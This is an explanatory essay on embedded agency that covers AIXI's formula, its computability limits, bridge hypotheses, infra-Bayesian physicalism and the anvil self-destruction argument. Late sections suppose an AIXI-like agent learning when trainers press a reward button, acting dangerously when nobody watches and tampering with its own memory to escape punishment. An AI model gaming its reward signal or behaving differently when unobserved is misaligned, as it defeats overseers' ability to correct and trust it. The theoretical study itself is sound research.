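# Whether AI agents that are part of the physical world need to understand themselves in order to act coherently

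## AIXI, and agents that are part of their world

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Mathematical theories of ideal agents usually treat the agent as separate from the world and connected to it by fixed channels. A real machine is part of the world it acts on. Its processor obeys the same physics as the table under it, and the machine can overheat, lose power, or come across its own source code in a file. Researchers call such an agent an embedded agent, and they disagree about how much it must understand about itself to act coherently.

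Much of the disagreement is about AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning and planning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could do the exact calculation, however long it ran, but AIXI is still used as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) ranks the framework as the best current account of machine intelligence in the limit, but lists among its shortcomings that AIXI cannot regard itself as part of its environment. Some critics go further and argue that an AIXI-like machine would eventually wreck its own hardware, which is known as the anvil problem.

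### Agent and environment

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with an agent that interacts with its environment in numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, and the environment, which is everything the agent interacts with, returns a percept. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can up to its horizon, the last cycle that counts in its planning. The horizon matters because a reward can come many cycles after the actions that led to it. For example, if a chess-playing agent is rewarded only for winning, it can rarely tell which move is better by looking one move ahead.

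Hutter models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape and reads its percepts from the other. Each machine also has a work tape for its own calculations, which the other machine cannot reach. As a result, nothing in the environment can affect the agent's calculation except through a percept. This separation was only bookkeeping in 2003, but most of the later criticism is about it.

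### The formula

An agent that knew its environment would only have to plan. AIXI has to act without that knowledge, so Hutter put a weighted collection of all the candidates in the place of the true environment. The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Take a universal Turing machine, one that can imitate any other machine if it gets the right program, and produce its program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The Solomonoff prior of a data sequence is the probability that the machine's output begins with that sequence. A particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so every extra bit halves a program's weight. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, explain why the weights never add up to more than 1: the programs form a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. For AIXI, Hutter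 extended the prior to programs that read actions as well as print percepts. (The name joins "AI" to ξ, the Greek letter xi, his symbol for the prior.)

AIXI's action in cycle *k* is then, in the notation of Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

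Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *m* is the horizon, *U* is the universal machine, *q* is a program for an environment and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, print exactly the percepts *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. The percepts before cycle *k* have already happened, so a program that would have printed anything else in those cycles contributes nothing. AIXI learns only by eliminating these contradicted programs, which reduces the total weight and so gives each remaining program a larger share of it.

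The square bracket adds up the rewards along one possible future. The alternating operators to its left then work backwards from the horizon, cycle *m*. For each action available at that cycle, they average over the percepts that might follow, and they keep the action with the highest average. They then repeat this one cycle earlier, using the values just found. Hutter notes that this is essentially expectimax, a search method used in game-playing programs. The averages represent what the environment may do, and the maxima represent AIXI's own later choices. The formula assumes that AIXI will still exist to make those choices and will make them in the same way.

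### Two programs and a surprise

Suppose that only two environment programs are in play, that the agent has a left and a right button, and that the horizon is two cycles. A three-bit program pays a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. A five-bit program pays 0 for left and 1 for right. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after dividing by the total. (AIXI can skip the division, since it rescales every option alike.)

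If the agent presses left first and the three-bit program is true, it gets 1, presses left again and ends with 2. If the five-bit program is true, the agent gets 0, switches to right and ends with 1. The expected total from pressing left first is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Pressing right first gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, so the agent presses left.

The reward is 0. The three-bit program would have printed 1, so it drops out of the sum. This leaves all the weight on the five-bit program, so the agent presses right.

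A small change in the rewards also shows why AIXI sometimes experiments. Suppose pressing left gives 1 under both programs, while pressing right gives 0 under the three-bit program and 3 under the five-bit one. Over a single cycle, left is better, with an expected reward of 1 against 0.6 for right. Over three cycles, pressing left every time gives 3, while trying right first and then pressing whichever button is better gives an expected 0.8 × (0 + 1 + 1) + 0.2 × (3 + 3 + 3) = 3.4. AIXI therefore tries right first when it has enough cycles remaining to use what it learns.

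Both programs take a button press as input and print a number. Neither of them contains the machine that compares 1.8 with 1.2. If one of the buttons cut that machine's power, an environment program could register the fact only in the percepts that it prints afterwards, or in printing none. (Some programs do stop, which is why the prior is strictly a semimeasure, with a total that can fall short of 1.)

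### What Hutter set out to do, and what the theorems cover

Hutter observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not by itself yield a machine that can drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody had stated those problems precisely. He proposed AIXI as such a statement, leaving aside how much computation it would require. His worked cases were predicting sequences, playing strategic games, minimising functions and learning from examples, and he described the agents in them as mainly bodiless. He warned that robots have additional problems. For example, a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly flat, then stop for good before it has had time to learn to recharge. He suggested building in some basic competence from the start, as evolution did with reflexes.

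The firmest results concern prediction. If a computable probability distribution generates the data, Solomonoff's predictions converge on the true probabilities. For binary data, the expected squared error, summed over all time, is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that distribution, plus a constant. AIXI's predictions of its percepts converge in a similar way, but only along the history it actually experiences. Hutter noted that an agent also needs good estimates for the actions it does not take in order to choose well, and the theorem does not guarantee those.

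Much less is certain about how well AIXI acts. Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal" but did not prove it in his paper. He also gave a simple reason for modest expectations. In one possible world, choosing action 1 first leads to full reward forever and choosing action 0 first leads to none. In another, the effects are reversed. No agent that starts out ignorant can do well in both. Any such agent can therefore make an irreversible early mistake, so critics need to show more than that AIXI can make one.

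Hutter proved AIXI Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class of environments, even one that always takes the same action. Leike and Hutter also note, in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias of its prior, so its performance need not approach the best possible even in the long run. A variant that randomises its actions somewhat does have a long-run guarantee. Finding an environment where AIXI does badly therefore contradicts no theorem. The embeddedness critics are concerned with a narrower kind of failure, which AIXI could not foresee because none of its hypotheses describes it.

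### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it gives nonzero probability. When the true environment is in that class, statisticians call this realizability, and game theorists say the prior has a "grain of truth".

Prediction can work without realizability, up to a point. A hypothesis that starts with a share of 0.2, like the five-bit program above, can beat the weighted mixture by at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of predictive accuracy in total, however long the data run. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's confidence may swing between hypotheses forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may misidentify causes. They write that it is unknown whether AIXI acts well under those conditions. The existing optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

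Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, call the assumption rather weak, because AIXI's class is so large. It is large enough for nearly anything except a world with AIXI in it. The reason lies in three grades of computability:

- A quantity is computable if some program works it out to any accuracy one asks for and then stops.
- It is lower semicomputable if some program produces a rising series of estimates that approaches the true value from below. The estimates carry no sign of how far there is still to go.
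- It is limit-computable if some program's estimates eventually settle on the true value, though they may go up and down on the way. One can stop such a program at any time and use its current answer, without knowing how good that answer is.

The Solomonoff prior is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below. It does this by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight to the estimate each time one prints the sequence in question. But the prior is not computable. If a program could compute it, another program could use it to print an endless sequence, choosing at each step a bit to which the prior gives a probability of at most one half. The prior of the growing sequence would at least halve with every bit and tend to zero. This is a contradiction, because a program of some fixed length *n* prints the sequence, so its prior can never fall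 below 2⁻ⁿ.

AIXI is not lower semicomputable, although every environment in its class is, because it has to compare the values of different actions, and the action that looks best on the present estimates may not look best as those estimates improve. Leike and Hutter prove that the actions of the infinite-horizon agent, as Hutter first defined it, are not even limit-computable, both because ties between actions are hard to detect and because this definition of value conditions on surviving for ever. They get a limit-computable agent by changing the definition of value and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best.

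A world containing AIXI therefore lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that when an AIXI agent's environment contains another AIXI agent, the true environment is missing from the class, so any analysis that assumes it is included no longer applies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find the same mismatch in a single agent whose hypotheses have to account for its own actions as well as its percepts. One repair is to give the agent and its hypotheses access to the same hypothetical device, a reflective oracle.

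AIXI*tl*, the computable version of AIXI that Hutter constructed, suggests that the difficulty does not come from incomputability alone and could remain in an agent that one could build. It compares policies, each a complete agent program that outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come. Before the first cycle, AIXI*tl* checks every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps the programs of at most *l* bits that have a proof that they never overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle it runs every remaining program for at most *t* steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that its estimates are always at least as high as those of any program within these limits that has such a proof. Each cycle takes on the order of 2ˡ × *t* steps, after an even longer set-up, and AIXI*tl* excludes programs that act well but cannot justify their estimates.

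AIXI*tl* is computable, so incomputability no longer excludes it from the worlds under consideration. But it still chooses actions by estimating the reward a policy would earn if it were connected to the world only by Hutter's two tapes, with its own work tape that the world cannot access.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and his only uncertainty is about which game he is playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, so her choice of action and the process by which she reaches it are both facts about that world.

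Alexei is a dualistic agent, separate from his environment except for an action channel and a percept channel, and AIXI is the mathematical theory of agents like him. When Hutter called AIXI "embedded" in an unknown environment in his 2003 paper, he meant that it was connected to the environment by two such channels. Two decades later, Wyeth and Hutter call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

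Demski and Garrabrant describe four differences between Emmy and Alexei, each of which removes something that AIXI's formula depends on. First, embedded agents have no well-defined input and output channels, whereas the formula treats actions as inputs to a program. If the world contains a second copy of Emmy, it is unclear which events count as her actions. Second, embedded agents are smaller than their environment, so Emmy cannot store one complete model of her world, let alone all the possible ones. Third, they can reason about and improve themselves, so Emmy may not choose by today's rule tomorrow, though every later maximum in the formula depends on her doing so. Fourth, they are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them, so whatever can break a chair can also break Emmy's reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these as separate problems. For instance,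 an agent can modify itself only because it has parts.

"Embedded Agency" objects that AIXI defines rational action only by making the agent much bigger than the world it acts in. The paper is explicit that its objection is not that AIXI is impossible to run. It says that idealisations are useful, and that an understanding of Emmy as good as the one AIXI gives of Alexei would be welcome.

None of this settles how much an agent that is part of its world, such as Emmy, must know about itself and its situation. A chess program can play well without any hypothesis about fire, even though its hardware could catch fire. But other machines will be able to damage, copy or rewrite themselves, and for them ignorance about themselves could be harmful.

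## What an agent would have to understand about itself

Researchers use the word "reflection" for several abilities that a machine can have separately. Take a delivery robot whose computer sits in a cabinet by the loading bay and steers the robot's body by radio. It may need to do any of the following:

- Locate itself. The robot has to know that the process running in the cabinet is its own computation, and not just another piece of warm office equipment.
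- Predict its own actions. It may expect, from its record so far, that it will take the ramp tomorrow and not the stairs.
- Evaluate actions it will not take. To choose the ramp for a good reason, it needs a sound estimate of what the stairs would have led to.
- Trust its own later reasoning. If it leaves a decision until tomorrow, it counts on tomorrow's program to decide well, even if an update changes that program overnight.

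A program can predict its next move from a log of its past moves without any hypothesis about the physical computer it runs on. Predicting its own behaviour can even interfere with an agent's ability to compare its options. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent certain of its own behaviour gives its other options a probability of zero, and the usual formula for the expected value of those options then divides zero by zero. In the related five-and-ten problem, an agent's proofs about its own behaviour lead it to take the smaller of two banknotes. Trust is also difficult to justify mathematically, because the Löbian obstacle prevents a consistent proof-based agent from proving in general that its own kind of reasoning is sound.

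### Coherent behaviour

An agent behaves coherently, in the sense used here, if it will carry out the plans it relies on and its valuations do not rest on false assumptions about itself. If the delivery robot rolls down into the basement because it plans to climb back up tomorrow, but tonight's update will remove its climbing routine, it is relying on a plan it will not carry out. If it prefers a long route because it assumes its worn-out battery is new, its valuation rests on a false assumption about itself. But if it takes a wrong turn because its map is out of date, it is still coherent, since its mistake is about the building.

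An agent can be coherent in this sense without understanding itself. A thermostat is coherent because it makes no plans and assumes nothing about itself. AIXI does plan, and its planning assumes that it will keep choosing by the same rule. If that assumption is true, AIXI can also be coherent without any self-knowledge. Problems arise when an agent's planning depends on a false assumption about itself.

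None of this requires consciousness. Rob Bensinger writes about what a machine believes and perceives, but *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) explains that he means only that the machine weights predictions and selects actions as though it had the belief. An agent also doesn't need a drive to survive in order to understand itself. The robot could have an exact model of its cabinet and no preference about what happens to it. Conversely, it could learn to avoid ledges because its trainers punish it near them, without any idea of what a fall would do to its circuits.

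Sensor data about the hardware are not enough either. If a sensor reported the contents of the machine's memory chips, AIXI could learn to predict its readings very well, as with any other sensor. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) argues that AIXI would still calculate as if its later actions were bound to follow from its present memories, whatever happened to the chips.

### Bridge hypotheses

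Bensinger's posts set out ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bensinger calls the problem of self-location "naturalized induction". Induction is using past data to predict what comes next. The leading theories of induction, including Solomonoff's, do not let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world.

Bensinger imagines an agent called Cai that has received the colours cyan, magenta and yellow in the groups CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and has to predict the next group. Cai starts by assuming that it is the black tile in the centre of a three-by-three grid. Every tile is white, black or grey and changes by fixed laws that depend only on its immediate neighbours. Cai senses the four tiles that touch it, and supposes that the letters in each group stand for the southern, western, northern and eastern tiles, in that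 order.

Bensinger gives two explanations of the data. In the first, cyan always means a black tile, yellow a white one and magenta a grey one. This rule is simple, but the grid then needs complicated laws, with exceptions for tiles between particular neighbours. In the second, a grey tile to the north looks cyan to Cai, as a black one would. With that one quirk in Cai's eyesight, the grid needs only one law, that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Both explanations fit everything Cai has seen so far, but they predict different colours from here on.

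The part of each explanation that connects colours with tiles is a bridge hypothesis, a belief about which physical process corresponds to the agent's own experiences and computations. Bensinger wants agents to assign probabilities to bridge hypotheses and revise them like any other beliefs, and he warns that complexity must count against them. An agent that ignored the complexity of its bridges could maintain that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each of the apricot's atoms to some complex experience. An agent that insisted on the simplest possible bridge would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own perceptions.

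Cai also computes, which a plain black tile is too simple to do. Either the computing happens outside the grid or the grid is more complicated than Cai supposes, so Cai needs further hypotheses about what it runs on. Bensinger imagines an AI that examines itself under a microscope and finds transistors with positive or negative voltages. It would still have to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data and which to a 0. Once it has this bridge between voltages and data, even a reading of its memory use becomes evidence about the world, because the world must contain a copy of it with at least that much memory.

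Designers could instead build in a bridge axiom, a fixed link between the agent's data and physics that the agent never doubts. Bensinger objects that the designers themselves are not certain how the machine's data arise from physics, and that a fixed link is especially risky if the hardware will change. But he also calls bridge hypotheses extremely awkward in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (Bensinger, 2014), because they draw a permanent line between two kinds of belief, and the designers may penalise complexity wrongly on one side of it. A scheme that suits one brain might also fail when that brain's visual area expands onto new hardware.

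### What AIXI can and cannot locate

According to Bensinger, AIXI has a bridge axiom that its percepts are the output of a program, and it can never consider any other link between its percepts and the world. This is right, but the programs in AIXI's hypothesis class can still differ about where its data come from. One program might simulate the physics of an entire laboratory and print the readings of one simulated camera, while another might run the same physics and print the readings of the camera beside it. By weighing such programs against the evidence, AIXI can learn where its data come from, and in that sense it can deal with Cai's colours.

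The agent cannot learn where its actions come from. Every program in the class has to insert the actions it is given somewhere in its simulated laboratory, for instance as voltages on the wire to a motor. The simulation may well include a computer at the other end of that wire. If something crushes that computer, the program can make the motor stop responding, but it cannot stop the actions from arriving, because they are already on the tape when the program reads them.

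This is why AIXI can't learn directly about its own fate from the fate of an identical machine. Bensinger compares AIXI with a person, who can learn about her own mind by watching what brain damage or drugs do to others, since she regards herself as one of them. Suppose that AIXI watches a technician drill through the memory of its twin, which then drives in circles. AIXI can learn a precise law about machines with drilled memories. It may well apply that law to the body at the end of its own wire, and expect that body to stop obeying if its memory is drilled, provided that one law for both machines makes a shorter program than a law with an exception. But AIXI can't make the most important inference, that its own reasoning would go wrong in the same way, because none of the hypotheses in its class has that reasoning taking place in the machine.

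### Stating the problem exactly

Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses a set of possible environments, a weight for each environment and a way to score predictions. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) looked for equivalents of these for an agent that is part of its environment, and found open questions about all three.

Most programs do not contain the agent, so it would be strange to test the agent on them. But nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a program to contain, or "embed", a given algorithm. The set of environments also has to include the real world, and Soares warns against assuming that present-day physics describes it correctly. Scoring is also hard, because an embedded agent can build itself new sensors or make its surroundings duller and therefore easier to predict, and it is unclear whether it deserves credit for either. Finally,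 the weights ought to favour simple worlds, but simplicity is hard to define over a set of worlds that nobody has yet specified.

A learner may also be too big to fit in any of the worlds it considers. Soares imagines one that considers only environment programs shorter than *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per turn. It has to run them all to make a prediction, so it takes more than *t* steps itself, and so does any world that contains it. The learner would therefore "assign zero probability to its own existence". Soares gives AIXI*tl* as an example, although Hutter's construction limits the policies rather than the environments. The argument applies to any learner that runs all its candidate worlds in full.

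### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) is one detailed attempt to build self-location into the mathematics. It starts from the length of AIXI's hypotheses. The laws of physics do not single out any observer, so a program that predicts one machine's percepts also needs a bridge rule that specifies where in the universe that machine is. Kosoy and Appel think the bridge rule is probably longer than the laws. They also think an agent with such hypotheses initially finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in space as that it is a robot.

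A defender of AIXI can reply that a few thousand extra bits do little harm, since the length of the true program limits the total error of Solomonoff's predictions. Kosoy and Appel answer that the extra bits may harm practical learners far more, especially when they have to act. Their example is an agent rewarded only for entering the right password. Each extra digit adds only about 3.3 bits to the description of the game but multiplies the number of possible passwords by ten.

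They also describe a fault that would make an AIXI-like agent take seriously the possibility that a towel thrown over its camera will change the laws of physics. The towel turns all the camera's pixels black, which is a complicated event in physical terms but a very simple one in terms of percepts. A program in which the laws of physics change as soon as all the pixels go black is therefore only slightly longer than the true one.

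In their own theory, each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent cannot work out what every program outputs, so it is uncertain about many of the outputs, as a person is uncertain about 37 × 43 before working it out. Different hypotheses may describe the physical world in quite different terms, such as atoms or quantum fields.

An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the physical universe runs. Roughly, the universe counts as running a computation when, and only when, changing that computation's entry in the table would force some physical fact to change. Suppose a pocket calculator is displaying 1591, the answer to 37 × 43. If the table had a different entry for 37 × 43, the calculator would have to display something else, so the universe is running that computation.

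The agent's own source code is one of the programs in the table. To find itself, the agent works out on which histories of actions and percepts the universe runs that code, so it doesn't need to be told where it is running. Kosoy and Appel identify the agent with the program. If the world contains a copy of the agent, its choice on a given history therefore covers every place where the universe runs that program on that history. Copies that someone has started up with false memories are an exception, because the agent counts an action on a history as its own only if the universe ran its code at every earlier step.

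Ordinary probabilities are not enough for this. If each hypothesis were a single probability distribution, the bridge transform would imply, more or less, that every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a hypothesis be a whole set of distributions, and the agent judges a policy by the worst expected loss that any of them gives. (This is the "infra-Bayesian" part.)

Under this theory, the agent needs its own source code and must trust both its memory and the computer on which it runs other programs, even though that hardware may be failing. Its goals must concern which computations take place, not physical things as such, so an agent that wants diamonds would have to value simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. The mathematics also requires that an additional computation can never make an outcome worse by the agent's standards, which means the agent could not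 wish that some experience had never happened. People often do wish this, and Kosoy regards the conflict as the strongest objection to the theory. She and Appel showed that self-location can be written into an agent's hypotheses, but when they published the theory they had not proved that such an agent loses less reward while learning than a dualistic one.

### Showing one's code

Soares also invented games in which a machine's computation affects the outcome other than through its actions. One, from 2014, takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid world where robots can inspect one another's programs. A robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another, called Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega is willing to swap but lacks the computing resources to simulate a large program and check whether Rob will keep the bargain, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory. It trades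 only if they contain a simple program that will clearly drop Rob's cargo on the next turn and do nothing else.

A short fixed program wins the $100, but AIXI*tl* never does when Rob runs it, however often the game is repeated. AIXI*tl* writes its actions to a single output register and cannot change the other registers, which contain its own program.

The game exposes a real limit of AIXI*tl*, but it is mostly a limit on control. An agent that understood its registers perfectly would also lose if it could write to only one of them. A programmer could also get round the problem while giving the agent hardly any self-knowledge. The programmer could let AIXI*tl* submit a complete new program for the robot as its action, keep a backup of AIXI*tl*, and reload the backup once the new program has run. The agent can then learn by trial and error which programs lead to a reward. Soares warned that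 if AIXI*tl*'s output overwrote its own code, the result would no longer be AIXI*tl*, and we could say very little about how it would behave. The backup avoids this as long as nothing interferes with it, but the agent would not know that it had a backup to protect.

### Heating Up

In another game from 2014, called Heating Up, Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but has to do a long calculation to find out how to exploit it. If both cooperate, each gets 2. Exploiting a cooperative Omega gives Rob 3 and Omega nothing, and if Omega defects, each gets 1. Omega can measure Rob's temperature, and it defects if Rob heats up. Rob therefore does best to stay cool, cooperate and take the 2. AIXI*tl* gets only 1, because it works through a vast number of programs on every turn and has no way of pausing. (Omega's rule is a crude one. A machine that runs hot whatever it intends gives nothing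 away by its temperature.)

Soares's 2015 paper has a simpler version without Omega. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes a single prize, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but to work out how, the agent has to reverse a hash, which takes an extremely large amount of computation. A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent. If the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes and the reward is 0, whichever action it takes.

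Soares claims that Hutter's framework cannot express this game. He is criticizing a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Hutter, which adds up the rewards an agent would earn in all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. Suppose that two machines both output P, the first straight away and the second after an hour of failed attempts on the hash that left it too hot. In the game, the first machine gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0, but an environment program would have to give both the same reward because it receives the same input from each.

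Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on extending AIXI, replies in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) that the example is "not very good". He argues that if an approximation of AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn their effects, including heat. If it lacks that control, he finds the game somewhat unfair, though the agent could still learn to predict that it will heat up, given some experience of similar situations. He adds that the details depend on which part of the system one treats as AIXI.

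He is right about the learning. Suppose the machine has a small controller and a large processor, and one of the controller's actions is to start the processor working on the hash. Heat is then like any other consequence of an action. After a few games in which it ran the processor and lost the prizes, an AIXI approximation in the controller would settle for the single prize, without needing to know that the processor was part of the same machine.

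But this answer works by treating the processor as part of the environment. The controller also computes and gives off heat, and no environment program receives that heat as input. The omission is harmless if the heat is too slight to matter, but with a sensitive enough thermometer, the original difficulty would return for the controller. Soares's formal point about what Hutter's framework can score therefore still holds, but it does not show that a practical machine would keep losing its prizes.

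Wyeth's answer also relies on experience. An agent can learn from losing a few prizes, but some machines will not survive their first overheating. An agent with a good bridge hypothesis could watch other computers burn out and infer that it would too. An AIXI approximation would have to reach a similar prediction from its percepts, using some program that happens to treat the processor it runs on like all the others, and it would still leave out the effect on its own reasoning.

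Wyeth proposes a harder version of the game, in which overheating makes the hardware take actions that the agent did not choose. (Radiation that flips bits in a robot's memory would cause the same trouble.) He argues that AIXI would fail to learn this, because it plans its own decisions and does not predict them. In Soares's version, the agent can act on a good plan to take one prize once it has learned what heat does, but in Wyeth's it keeps relying on plans that the overheated machine will not carry out.

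## The argument that an AIXI-like agent would destroy itself

Critics of AIXI have long expected that an AIXI-like machine would sooner or later destroy the computer it runs on because it doesn't understand itself. They think this would happen by accident, during an ordinary experiment.

### Where the argument comes from

In 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, Yudkowsky criticised how AIXI would play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would betray even its own mirror image, because it would not recognise that both must make the same choice.

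The anvil example comes from a 2008 blog comment by Yudkowsky, who was answering people who thought that anyone with enough computing power could build a working AI out of AIXI*tl*. He replied that AIXI and AIXI*tl* would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens", to test the hypothesis that doing so would bring a reward. He wrote that neither can conceive of an outside event changing how it computes. For the same reason, he thought AIXI could not understand what a drug is, let alone suicide.

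Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox made a plainer version of this point in a 2012 book chapter, crediting Daniel Dewey. AIXI's definition assumes that the agent will keep choosing the best action until its horizon, even when something is certain to destroy the machine making the choices. By then *AIXI and Existential Despair*, a post on the online forum Less Wrong, had argued that such an agent would behave erratically even if nothing could damage it.

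The fullest treatment is Bensinger's 2014 dialogue, *The Problem with AIXI*. One speaker, Rob, presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own. The other, Xia, is an invented defender of AIXI who proposes a series of repairs.

### The premises

Taken together, these writings contain an argument with five premises:

1. No hypothesis in AIXI's class describes an event that changes AIXI's own computation.
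2. Experience cannot make up for this gap.
3. Sooner or later, some hypothesis will make a fatal act look worth testing.
4. The agent cannot undo the act or learn from it.
5. Patches that leave out the missing self-knowledge will fail, so designers need progress on reflection.

The prediction that the machine will destroy itself depends on the first four claims. The fifth is advice about research based on that prediction, but one could accept either without the other.

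### A thousand steps

Suppose an AIXI-like agent has 1,000 steps left before its horizon and earns a reward of 1 per step for its ordinary work. An anvil hangs from a hoist above its computer. Releasing the anvil takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing.

The agent considers two possibilities. With probability 0.99, the anvil makes no difference to later rewards, so the agent earns 1 in each of the remaining 999 steps. With probability 0.01, the anvil somehow improves matters, and the agent earns 10 in each of those steps, or 9,990 in total. The expected total from releasing the anvil is

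$$0.99 \times 999 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990 \approx 1{,}089,$$

against 1,000 for leaving it alone. The agent releases the anvil, which crushes the computer.

Now suppose the agent gives probability *p* to the actual outcome, in which all reward ends, and divides the rest between the other two possibilities in the same ratio as before. Releasing the anvil is then worth (1 − *p*) × 1,089. The agent refrains only if this is less than 1,000, which requires *p* to be more than about 8.2%.

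The agent does not need to know why the reward would end, because self-knowledge affects its decision only through the probabilities it assigns. A 10% suspicion that all later rewards will be zero is enough to stop it from releasing the anvil, even if it has no theory of its own hardware. An agent with a complete theory of its hardware would still release the anvil if it put the risk at 5%.

If the agent sees no danger (*p* is zero), it would test the anvil even if it gave the jackpot a probability of only about 1 in 9,000, because a failed test would lose it only one step. Under AIXI's prior, a program that is 13 bits longer than its rival has roughly that much weight relative to it. With 12 or fewer steps left, the agent would leave the anvil alone because it would have too little time to collect the higher reward.

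### Whether AIXI can represent the danger

The first premise is true by definition, since AIXI's hypotheses all take its actions as input from outside. Defenders dispute how much this matters. One of three AIXI researchers who commented anonymously on Bensinger's posts considered what would happen if damage to the agent's chip swapped "left" and "right". To AIXI, this is just another environment, in which it thinks it chose "left" and sees the right arm stretch out.

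The researcher argued that AIXI's hypothesis class already covers every computable scrambling of its actions or its sensor readings in this way, and that no agent could cope with a scrambling that was not computable. Nor did the researcher see anything special about death. For the purpose of choosing an action, a black screen and the lowest possible reward for ever are as bad as death, and AIXI has programs that predict exactly that. In the example, such a program could hold the 8% that saves the agent. (Whether a program that simply stops could do the same job is a further dispute.)

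This answer covers the consequences of damage that reach AIXI through its percepts, but not a change in how AIXI will choose afterwards. AIXI can still expect the anvil to be bad for it, even if it gets the reason wrong. Its survival depends on whether experience would make that expectation strong enough.

### Teaching AIXI to be afraid

Xia proposes to teach AIXI with rewards. Hutter had suggested that a human could watch AIXI and press a reward button whenever it did the right thing. A trainer could also lower the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, or raise it as AIXI backs away from a volcano. Xia thinks AIXI would generalise well from such lessons, so that if its reward had fallen as it got closer to each of eight deadly things, it would approach a ninth with caution.

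Rob replies that some dangers come without warning. Trainers can punish a robot searching for a cancer cure whenever it goes near a cliff, because it can do its job without cliffs, but a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement is fatal. Punishment may also fail if AIXI tampers with its own memory, since it could forget the tampering along with the punishment.

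His more serious objection is that AIXI would learn when its trainers press the button rather than what is deadly. It might predict that the trainers would not notice a sufficiently exotic threat, and so expect no punishment. It might also observe that punishments come only when a human hand is near the button. A good learner would then approach the cliff edge when nobody was there, and would receive no punishment.

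The punishments would also have to be large. In the example above, an expected punishment of 89 is enough to deter the agent. But if the agent gave the jackpot a 10% probability, the trainers would need an expected punishment of nearly 900. Rob estimates that to make AIXI fear a cliff as much as we would like it to fear death, the punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn. Fear of the button might then dominate everything the agent did. Infinite punishments would be worse, because even a tiny probability of an infinite punishment would outweigh every other consideration.

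One of the anonymous researchers was more hopeful, because adults teach children about danger in much the same way, by making dangerous things unpleasant and sometimes by deceiving them. The researcher thought AIXI might even be easier to raise than a teenager, because it never explores more than its expected rewards justify, but conceded that keeping this up over long periods might be very hard in practice.

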